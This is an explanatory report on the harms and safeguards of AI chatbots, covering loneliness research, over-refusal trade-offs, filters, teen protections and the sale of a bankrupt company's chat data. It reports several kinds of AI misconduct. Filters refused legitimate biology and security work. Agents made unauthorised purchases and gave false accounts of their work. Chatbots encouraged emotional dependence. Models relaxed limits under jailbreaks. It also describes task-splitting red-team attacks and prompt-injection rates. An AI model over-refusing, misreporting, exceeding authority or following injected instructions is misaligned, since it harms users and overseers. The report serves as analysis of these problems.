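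Following people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect, because researchers can check which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. Increased use also predicted more emotional isolation, measured with a single question, but it did not significantly predict lower scores on the broader and more stable measure of social connection. The study's evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore somewhat firmer than its evidence for the reverse.

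*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. It links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the people who left may have differed in ways the correction missed.

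Trials that assign people to use a companion chatbot have mostly found no effect on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika made no significant overall difference to their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

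*No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 new university students. Talking to a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it. This result gives little reason for concern if a lonely student uses an app instead of a journal, but more if the app takes the place of another student.

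The best evidence that using AI can cause loneliness comes from a trial that took it away from people who already used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, while software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, although only 442 people answered that survey.

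Most of these users had no emotional bond with ChatGPT. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. An assistant can apparently reduce human contact just by being good at small tasks, even if users aren't attached to it.

The effect was small, and giving up AI made no significant difference to participants' emotional state. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that someone who depended on it might refuse. The benefit of giving up AI was greater for people who had held their accounts longer, but it did not vary with the time they spent on AI each day. Zhao and colleagues have shown that ordinary use can make people slightly lonelier, but not that very heavy use is worse. Researchers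 can hardly assign people to months of heavy use, so the harm to the heaviest users, if any, remains uncertain.

### How many users are in distress

In an October 2025 statement, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show various signs of serious difficulty in their conversations. The last column below applies those shares to 1.2 billion weekly users, the total in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

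| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

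The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed since 2025 and apply to everyone in the newer total. OpenAI's May 2026 update gave no new shares. One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had mental-health experts review them, and measured how often such conversations occurred in ChatGPT. Detecting something so rare is difficult. If 700 of every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everybody else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The apparent share would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. On the other hand, its system can't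 find people who never write about their distress. Even clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

The table counts people who appear to be in difficulty, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Someone who writes about a suicide plan may have had it for weeks, and ChatGPT may have helped, made things worse or changed nothing. The row on attachment comes closer to measuring a possible effect of the product, but those people may already have been isolated.

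In October 2025 GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but taking 9% of 1.8 million would not show how many people get a bad answer each week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its newer mental-health tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that bad responses in real conversations had fallen by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject, but didn't publish the rate that remained. Counting harm would also require knowing how often a bad response changed what the person did.

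### One user in 10,000

If a harm reaches one in 10,000 of OpenAI's weekly users, the sum is:

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000 people a week

The rate is only an example, applied here to all users in a given week. If the harm instead reached one in 10,000 of those who show signs of suicidal planning, it would affect 180 people. For all users, the yearly total could be as low as 120,000 if the same people are affected every week, or above 6 million if they are entirely new people each week. The calculation assumes that the product caused the harm, and that a rate measured in one group of users holds for the rest, including those who write in other languages or are much younger.

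The man with the sore knee shows how such a rate might come about. Suppose that in one week 1% of users ask about a painkiller, 1% of those users take a blood thinner, half of them get no warning, and 1% of those not warned have a serious bleed as a result. That makes 600 people, or one user in two million. These percentages are invented, and changing any of them would change the total in proportion. But a company could estimate most of them and then know which step to work on.

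Trials like those above can't detect harms this rare. At a weekly rate of one in 10,000, Fang and colleagues would have expected about 0.4 cases among their 981 participants over four weeks. A trial can correctly find no average effect while a few members of the public are seriously harmed, as families allege in lawsuits over deaths.

Benefits also grow with the number of users. If one user in 1,000 gets help that matters, such as a push to see a doctor, that is 1.2 million people a week. These benefits don't cancel out the harm to the 120,000, because they are different people and a death is not comparable to a useful conversation. But a large number of harmed people isn't enough to show that the public would be better off without the product. That also depends on what those people would have done otherwise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research suggesting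 that companions may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress.

Safeguards also make mistakes at this scale. One that wrongly treats one user in 1,000 as a danger to themselves affects 1.2 million people a week. The harm depends on how the safeguard responds. Showing an unnecessary hotline number is a small annoyance, but ending the conversation could cut someone off from the only thing they were willing to talk to that night. A company that counts only dangerous answers would miss this harm and see the stricter safeguard as an improvement.

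OpenAI checked whether its notes on earlier risks had this kind of side effect. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them. That is reassuring for ordinary requests such as recipes and homework, but OpenAI would need to find out whether the more cautious replies still helped people who want to talk about suicidal thoughts and aren't in immediate danger.

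## Safeguards in general-purpose assistants

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Developers call the second failure over-refusal. If the app had refused to discuss painkillers, the man with the sore knee would probably have read the same dose off the packet. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use several safeguards in sequence, so no single one has to be strict enough to catch every harmful request.

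### The usage policy and the system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a usage policy that prohibits customers from using the model for some purposes and sets extra requirements for high-risk ones. The policy can't stop anybody by itself, but Anthropic uses it to decide what the other safeguards should block. For example, Fable 5.1 may look for security holes in a program's source code but not in a compiled program, because searching compiled programs is more useful to attackers. Someone who has lost the source code of an old program therefore can't use Fable 5.1 to check it, and more accurate filters wouldn't change that.

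Anthropic uses the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer app, to instruct the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does, and to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder. Anthropic ran the same tests on Fable 5.1 with this prompt and through the API without a system prompt.

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
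|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Appropriate conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Appropriate conversations about elections | 90% | 88% |

The margins of error for the self-harm conversations are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, but the improvement is larger than the two combined. The difference for elections is well within the margin of error.

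Harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rise in the over-refusal rate can mean many wrong refusals. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1% are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the system prompt would cut the number of harmful replies from 533 to 47 and raise the number of wrong refusals from zero to 3,366. That is about seven wrong refusals for each harmful reply prevented. Whether this is worth it depends on how bad the harmful replies are. The 1% figure is invented, and real requests may be easier or harder than Anthropic's test prompts.

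### Input filters

An input filter checks a request before the user gets an answer. Fable 5.1's filter for hacking works in two stages. A probe, a simple classifier, screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model helps decide whether to block it. If the exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

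In Anthropic's own test, this filter caught practically all the harmful examples. Its rate of false alarms is harder to determine. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when it launched the previous version, Fable 5, in June, acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms. The rate also varies widely between users, since a biologist could trigger the filters every day while a novelist might never do so. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work, after flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Another tester, Vals AI, found that it refused nearly all biology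 and cybersecurity questions.

Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive security work than Fable 5, but it still produces false alarms. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) calculates from Anthropic's results that the security filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, by 5.1 points, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The 0.34% over-refusal rate in the table doesn't include these false alarms, because Anthropic measured it without its production filters. A company can therefore report almost no over-refusal by its model while the finished product turns away many legitimate users.

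### Trained refusals

During training, a model also learns to decline some requests and to answer only the safe part of others. Anthropic tested this in Claude Code, its programming agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects. It ran each request ten times, without the additional filters.

| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
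| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |

Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more often than Opus 5, but it also failed to help with legitimate ones more often. Mythos 5.1, the newest of the three, refused malicious requests about as often as Sonnet 5 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. Better training can therefore reduce one kind of error without a matching rise in the other. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors, refuses fewer harmless ones and adds fewer judgmental caveats.

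Refusals can be incomplete. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to give a dose for an injection but then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counts many such replies as failures, even when they discourage drug use. Someone who works at a needle exchange might disagree with that grading. All the published rates have this problem because they depend on the company's view of what counts as harm.

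Users can also try to talk a model out of refusing, which is called jailbreaking. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist if the user called the request an academic exercise.

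### Output filters and monitoring of accounts

An output filter checks the model's answer, which is useful when the request looks innocent. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists work on classifiers that read a model's internal activity and help interrupt forbidden answers in real time. Anthropic's two-stage filter was trained on whole exchanges and can block a conversation, so it acts partly as both an input and an output filter. False alarms from an output filter can be more annoying than those from an input filter, since the user may lose an answer halfway through.

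Both kinds of filter have trouble detecting a harmful project that someone has split into harmless parts. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known security holes. It sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, the testers asked for pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix for a hole or an explanation of how that type of hole works. In four of those sessions they got a working attack, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so Fable 5.1 may have added little. Still, the filters could not have detected the purpose from the pieces.

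Monitoring accounts can help with this because it covers many conversations. OpenAI combines warning signs from separate chats, investigates abuse after it happens, and has trained Astra to refuse more when an account appears high-risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists threat intelligence and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Monitoring is weaker against somebody who opens a new account for each part of a project, and an investigation can't take back an answer the user already has. Wrongly flagging an account also does more harm than one wrong refusal, because it affects the user's later requests too.

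Companies can also relax a safeguard based on what they know about an account. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everybody and lets organisations doing security or biomedical work apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). This is probably the best remedy for the biologist's false alarms, though a student working alone may not qualify.

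### "AI can make mistakes"

If a request passes all of these safeguards, the user gets an answer, often with a notice below it that AI can make mistakes. This warning burdens the company least because it doesn't block any requests, but it leaves users to find the mistakes themselves.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. The study randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual line at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of the groups also read about how language models work and why the risks arise.

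All participants then went through the same five conversations, with real ChatGPT answers about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information on a scale from 1 to 5, and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

Average trust was 2.73 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the usual line, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the models work made no clear additional difference. Confidence in deciding when to use AI did not improve, averaging 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. Many participants wrote that they should check important information but rarely said what they would check or how.

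The cards' effect depended on what people already knew. In the group that saw only the usual line, people with the least understanding of language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among people with this limited understanding, but only those who knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but did not change its appeal as company for someone who is lonely.

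The study can't show whether the usual warning has any effect, because every group saw a warning. It also measured what people said immediately after reading about bad answers, not what they would do with a real symptom a month later. One of the researchers sits on an OpenAI expert council. But the result fits the Oxford trial, where many people received a correct suggestion and didn't act on it. Lower trust could make that worse if it led people to ignore good advice to go to hospital.

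Zhou, Tu and colleagues recommend pairing a warning with something the user can do. For the man with the sore knee, the warning could be that the dose is not safe with blood thinners and that a pharmacist can check his other medicines. The usual disclaimer would not have helped him even if he had taken it seriously, because the app had made no factual mistake for him to find.

### The user these safeguards assume

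Most of these safeguards are designed on the assumption that the main threat is a malicious user. Jailbreak tests simulate such a user, as do many of Anthropic's longer test conversations, in which the user gradually steers the model towards harm. Other users are treated as competent adults who know what they want and can tell whether they got it. Exceptions for vulnerable users include the self-harm instructions on claude.ai, age checks, referrals to crisis services and parental controls. OpenAI and Anthropic also protect users from strangers who plant instructions in web pages and files. In one test of such attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

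The assumption is reasonable for a programmer who asks for a function that sorts invoices by date. She chose the task, she can run the code on last month's invoices, and she can ask for a correction if the order is wrong. Someone drafting a letter to his landlord about a boiler problem knows what happened and can cross out anything untrue. Both users know enough to judge the result, and can do so before it causes any harm.

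When an assistant can act for a user, the company can build in rules about when it should ask first. OpenAI's confirmation policy requires its agents to ask before certain actions, such as making a purchase. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy reduced the share of cases with unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The models still don't always ask when they should, but when they do, most people can tell whether they want to buy something.

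Even programmers can misjudge an agent's work if they rely on its own account of it. In tests designed to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done about four times as often as Astra. Beginners who can't read the code may miss a false report that a programmer might catch by running it.

The assumption often fails for medical questions. The man with the sore knee was an adult with no malicious intent, and his question would have passed all of these safeguards because asking about an ibuprofen dose doesn't violate any usage policy. Stricter safeguards would mainly have caused more refusals for other people.

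### Building on the model through the API

Many people use these models through another company's product. Suppose a small company builds a sleep coach on Claude through the API. The sleep coach keeps the model's trained refusals and Anthropic's production filters, and the company must follow the usage policy. The API does not include the claude.ai system prompt, so the sleep coach has only the instructions the company writes. If those cover only bedtime routines, the model's performance when a user mentions self-harm may be closer to the 60% in the first table than to the 94%. The tests did not include the production filters, which might improve on that figure.

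OpenAI's products also include instructions that a developer using the API can't assume are present. All of these products have a standard prompt intended to prevent deceptive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The confirmation policy is also text given to the agent. A developer who builds a shopping agent has to supply an equivalent, as well as the screen where customers approve payments.

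Anthropic requires companies that serve children to add safeguards, but for users in distress it only encourages developers to add protections comparable to its own. Safety instructions that are on by default, but that developers can switch off, would make more sense than a blank system prompt. A charity that advises drug users may need the model to discuss safer injection, and a fixed instruction against it would make the product useless. But the charity could switch off a protection it doesn't want more easily than the maker of the sleep coach could add one it has never thought of.

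Anthropic knows that the model sometimes validates self-harm as a way of coping, because its experts read the test conversations, while the maker of the sleep coach knows that its users are awake at night and often anxious. The maker may also be the only one able to recognise a particular user across several conversations, if Anthropic sees all the traffic as coming from one business customer. Anthropic publishes the claude.ai system prompt, so the maker could copy the relevant passages. It would still have to test them alongside its own instructions, because a line such as "keep replies short and soothing" could undo them.

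## Safeguards in products that depend on users' trust

Therapy apps, companions, health advisers, talking toys and sleep coaches all depend on users' trust. A sleep coach, for example, is useful only if people tell it why they lie awake and then try what it suggests. People check a product less when they trust it, and someone who asks a therapy app whether to confront her father can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code. People also tell these products more, so the company holds very sensitive records. Users may also be children, or ill in a way that affects their judgment.

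The replies that harm such users often don't break any rules. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), an assessment carried out with psychiatrists at Stanford, uses obsessive-compulsive disorder as its clearest example. People with the disorder feel an urgent need for reassurance, and the standard treatment has them go without it until the anxiety fades by itself. A chatbot that reassures them at any hour could therefore reinforce the disorder, even though no content filter would block its replies. The psychiatrists inferred this from how the treatment works and did not measure patients' symptoms.

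| | General-purpose assistant | Trust-dependent product |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed user | A competent adult who can judge the answer | Someone who may be young, unwell or lonely, and may not check |
| Main threat | A malicious user, or a stranger who plants instructions | The product's own ordinary replies, and signs of danger it misses |
| Purpose of safeguards | To keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it | To protect the user, and to bring in a person when the product isn't enough |
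| Acceptable error | Some wrong refusals, because the user can usually look elsewhere | Some unnecessary check-ins, because nobody can undo a missed crisis |
| Human backup | Usually none during the chat | A trained person who can step in within minutes |

The last column describes what these products need, and many of them don't have it.

### Scope and age

A company can start by limiting what the product does. A toy that only tells stories from a fixed collection has few ways to go wrong, and its maker can test for most of them.

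FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore, put OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in a teddy bear called Kumma. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that the bear had told its researchers where to find knives and matches in a home and, in longer conversations, had discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy took the bear off sale, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. Within weeks FoloToy was selling the bear again, after what it called a safety review. A chatbot should tell an adult who asks where people usually keep matches, but the same answer became dangerous when it came from a soft toy. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists AI toys as a whole as an "unacceptable" risk.

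A narrow scope limits the topics a product covers, but users still bring up whatever is on their minds. In Common Sense Media's tests, Wysa, a therapy app with more than six million users, kept to mental health but still handled serious illness badly.

A product can treat children differently only if it can identify them, and Wysa doesn't ask users whether they are children. According to Hoodline's *Seattle Parents Sound Alarm as Teen Therapy Bots Go Off the Rails* (2026), Wysa's terms accept users from the age of 13, Apple's store rates it as suitable from nine, and its chief executive calls it a self-help tool for adults. Asking users their age would help a little, though children can lie about it.

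The alternative is to estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's system uses the age a user gave, how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they talk about. Suppose a hypothetical system checks a million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors, and flags 90% of the minors but also 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults. Adjusting any real system to reduce one of these errors would increase the other. OpenAI lets wrongly flagged adults prove their age through an outside identity-checking service, so stricter protection for children means that some adults give up some privacy.

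### From noticing a crisis to calling somebody

A product often has to connect several remarks to detect a crisis. One Wysa tester mentioned vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, which together suggest bulimia to a clinician. Wysa offered breathing exercises and asked how the user felt about the changes. It began its crisis procedure only when a tester named a laxative.

The product then has to judge how serious the danger is. Clinicians do this by asking about plans, intent, recent behaviour and access to means. Wysa showed a menu of replies that included "You misunderstood", an option a frightened 13-year-old might well choose. When testers chose it, Wysa changed the subject.

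A hotline number is easy to give a user in crisis, but it leaves the next step to someone who may be in no state to take it. Common Sense Media found a better approach in Sonar and Alongside, two apps that schools give to their students. On Sonar, students text with trained people, while an AI suggests replies and flags concerns. On Alongside, students talk to a chatbot, which alerts school staff when it detects danger. When testers simulated crises in each app, a person phoned the test account's guardian and told the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Common Sense Media rated Sonar a "minimal" risk, Alongside "low" and Wysa "unacceptable".

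The 15-minute result comes from a handful of simulated crises, which can't show how well the apps work on a busy evening. At peak times a Sonar coach handles about 15 conversations an hour on average and sometimes 30 or more, and a tired coach may start to approve the AI's suggestions without much thought. Alongside's system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who relied on that label might have missed a student in danger. Common Sense Media thinks the school apps are safer because a person is in a position to catch the failures it found in the consumer apps, not because the AI avoids them.

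### Parents, affection and time limits

Some products contact a parent automatically, but only if the parent has set this up. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or never adopt them. An automatic alert also relies on the parent to help, whereas Sonar's staff can decide that phoning a particular parent would be dangerous.

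Limits on simulated affection are meant to stop users from treating the product as a partner or best friend. Wysa had no effective limit. When a test account posing as a minor sent it romantic messages, it replied, "Age is just a number". A company can ban romance fairly easily, but ordinary warmth is harder to limit. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, so a chatbot that refuses to flirt may still encourage attachment.

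A product can limit session length without anybody having to judge the tone of a conversation. The student chatbot Alongside closes the chat after 60 messages in three hours and refers the student to emergency numbers if needed. The cap could interrupt somebody who has just started talking about something serious, so it works best when a person is available to take over. Several of the consumer therapy apps instead rewarded return visits with streaks, coins or badges.

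### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI tried to add most of these safeguards to a general-purpose assistant. On 18 August 2026 it announced a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, and according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), it began releasing it worldwide the same day, on free and paid plans. ChatGPT for Teens isn't a separate app or model. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on when a user gives an age under 18 or OpenAI's system estimates one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised:

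- stronger protections on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content
- a Study Mode that gives hints, reminders that steer teenagers towards it, and Study Hours when it is on by default
- Quiet Hours and safety notifications for parents who link their account to their child's, with new notifications about eating disorders
- reminders to take breaks
- no romantic language, no encouragement of emotional dependence, and no suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings.

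Common Sense Media was well placed to check these promises because it had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts between 13 July and 17 August, and it repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period, mostly with default settings. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers recorded what each reply contained. The table shows the results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

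| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional to see | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Crisis support was the most serious of five areas of failure. After the launch, more than a quarter of the replies that should have included a resource had none. The share that included one fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies that could be chance. The share with a hotline number fell more, but the change varied widely by topic. It dropped from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Before the launch, ChatGPT asked a question in nearly all of these replies, often to check whether the teenager was faint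 or had taken something. Afterwards, it asked one in only 13%.

The psychiatrists nevertheless judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused to set a minimum calorie number or help hide symptoms from a parent, and it generally gave no instructions for self-harm. But in one conversation, after the tester described hearing voices following four days without sleep, the product interrupted with a prompt to choose between two responses. OpenAI was apparently collecting preference data from somebody who seemed to be having a psychotic episode.

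The parental alerts rarely arrived. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. In tests that ran for weeks, testers received four. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it came within an hour of testing on the subject. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, but the tests do show that parents can't assume all is well just because they haven't received an alert.

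ChatGPT still talked like a friend after the launch. Testers gave it 168 prompts about relationships and growing up, and most of its answers were much the same as before. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, but when asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as if it were the tester's partner.

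Homework help was easy to misuse. In Study Mode, a "Show me the answer" button often appeared, and a teenager could leave Study Hours by deleting the tag "@study" from a message. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, though it first showed a homework reminder in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of runs.

Age estimation also failed in these tests. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days while posing as young teenagers. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but the teen protections never turned on.

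Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. The group considers how severe and how likely each harm is, and failing to reliably detect even one severe harm is enough for the worst safety rating. ChatGPT fell below the required 95% for three of the five most severe harms. Its crisis referrals had also missed that mark before the new mode launched, so the rating doesn't mean that the mode made ChatGPT more dangerous overall.

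OpenAI disputes much of this. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI added this information to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer but didn't say how many, so the test is weaker than it first appears. Still, a family could easily make the same mistake and expect alerts during the first three hours.

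In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it deliberately let users exit Study Hours, choosing a flexible design over a hard lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. OpenAI says age estimation can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the system would never have worked, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use an adult account. OpenAI also says its larger dataset shows that under-18 users saw more hotline information over the period. That could be true even if each reply to a crisis became less likely to include hotline information, because more teenagers may have raised such subjects.

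The comparison has other weaknesses. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods, and OpenAI did update ChatGPT's default models in August. The group also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. This is a conflict of interest, but it is unlikely to explain a harsh rating. The results for alerts and homework are the most useful to parents because they describe what a family would get, whatever caused the change.

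### Privacy and closing the service

People who confide in a product need to know who will see what they write and what will happen to it later. OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats by default, as it does on adults', but the teenager or a parent can opt out. Other products make promises they cannot keep. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", although the company was storing the conversations.

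The therapy apps Earkick and Youper, which together reported more than three million users, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 while Common Sense Media was testing them. Users got no warning, no referral to other care, and no explanation of what would happen to their data. A hospital can't close a psychiatric ward this way. An app company could reasonably plan to give users several weeks' notice before closing, tell them where else to find help, let them download their records, and delete the rest.

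Character.AI's decline was slower and more public. The service let people talk to invented characters, which many teenagers treated as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters, and his family was one of several that sued. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It settled several lawsuits in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October.

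When Character.ai went bankrupt, its users' chats were among the assets it could sell. State attorneys general say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the use of the data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. Forty-two attorneys general later moved to block the sale.

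On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chats, but that no under-18 accounts or data will be transferred. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

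Excluding minors' accounts from the sale protects only the minors the company has identified. The chats of a 15-year-old who registered as 20 would probably go to the buyer with the adults'. The sale also includes the AI models. Jones argues that the court should first establish how the company built them and whether it had a right to the data, since deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. For adults, keeping the service running may be kinder than closing it suddenly. But users who confided in a character under one owner haven't agreed to share those chats with the next, and the company could have asked each of them before transferring the chats.

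### Label, marketing or use?

ChatGPT for Teens doesn't fit neatly into either column of the comparison above, and neither does ordinary ChatGPT when someone uses it to talk about a divorce. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) says that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which includes emotional support. It rated the major general-purpose assistants "unacceptable" for supporting teenagers' mental health, so the rating depended on how teenagers use the assistants, not on how companies label them.

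A product's label is the weakest basis for deciding which safeguards it needs, because the company chooses the label. If companies could avoid paying for crisis staff by calling a therapy app a self-help tool for adults, most would do so, and teenagers would keep downloading the app.

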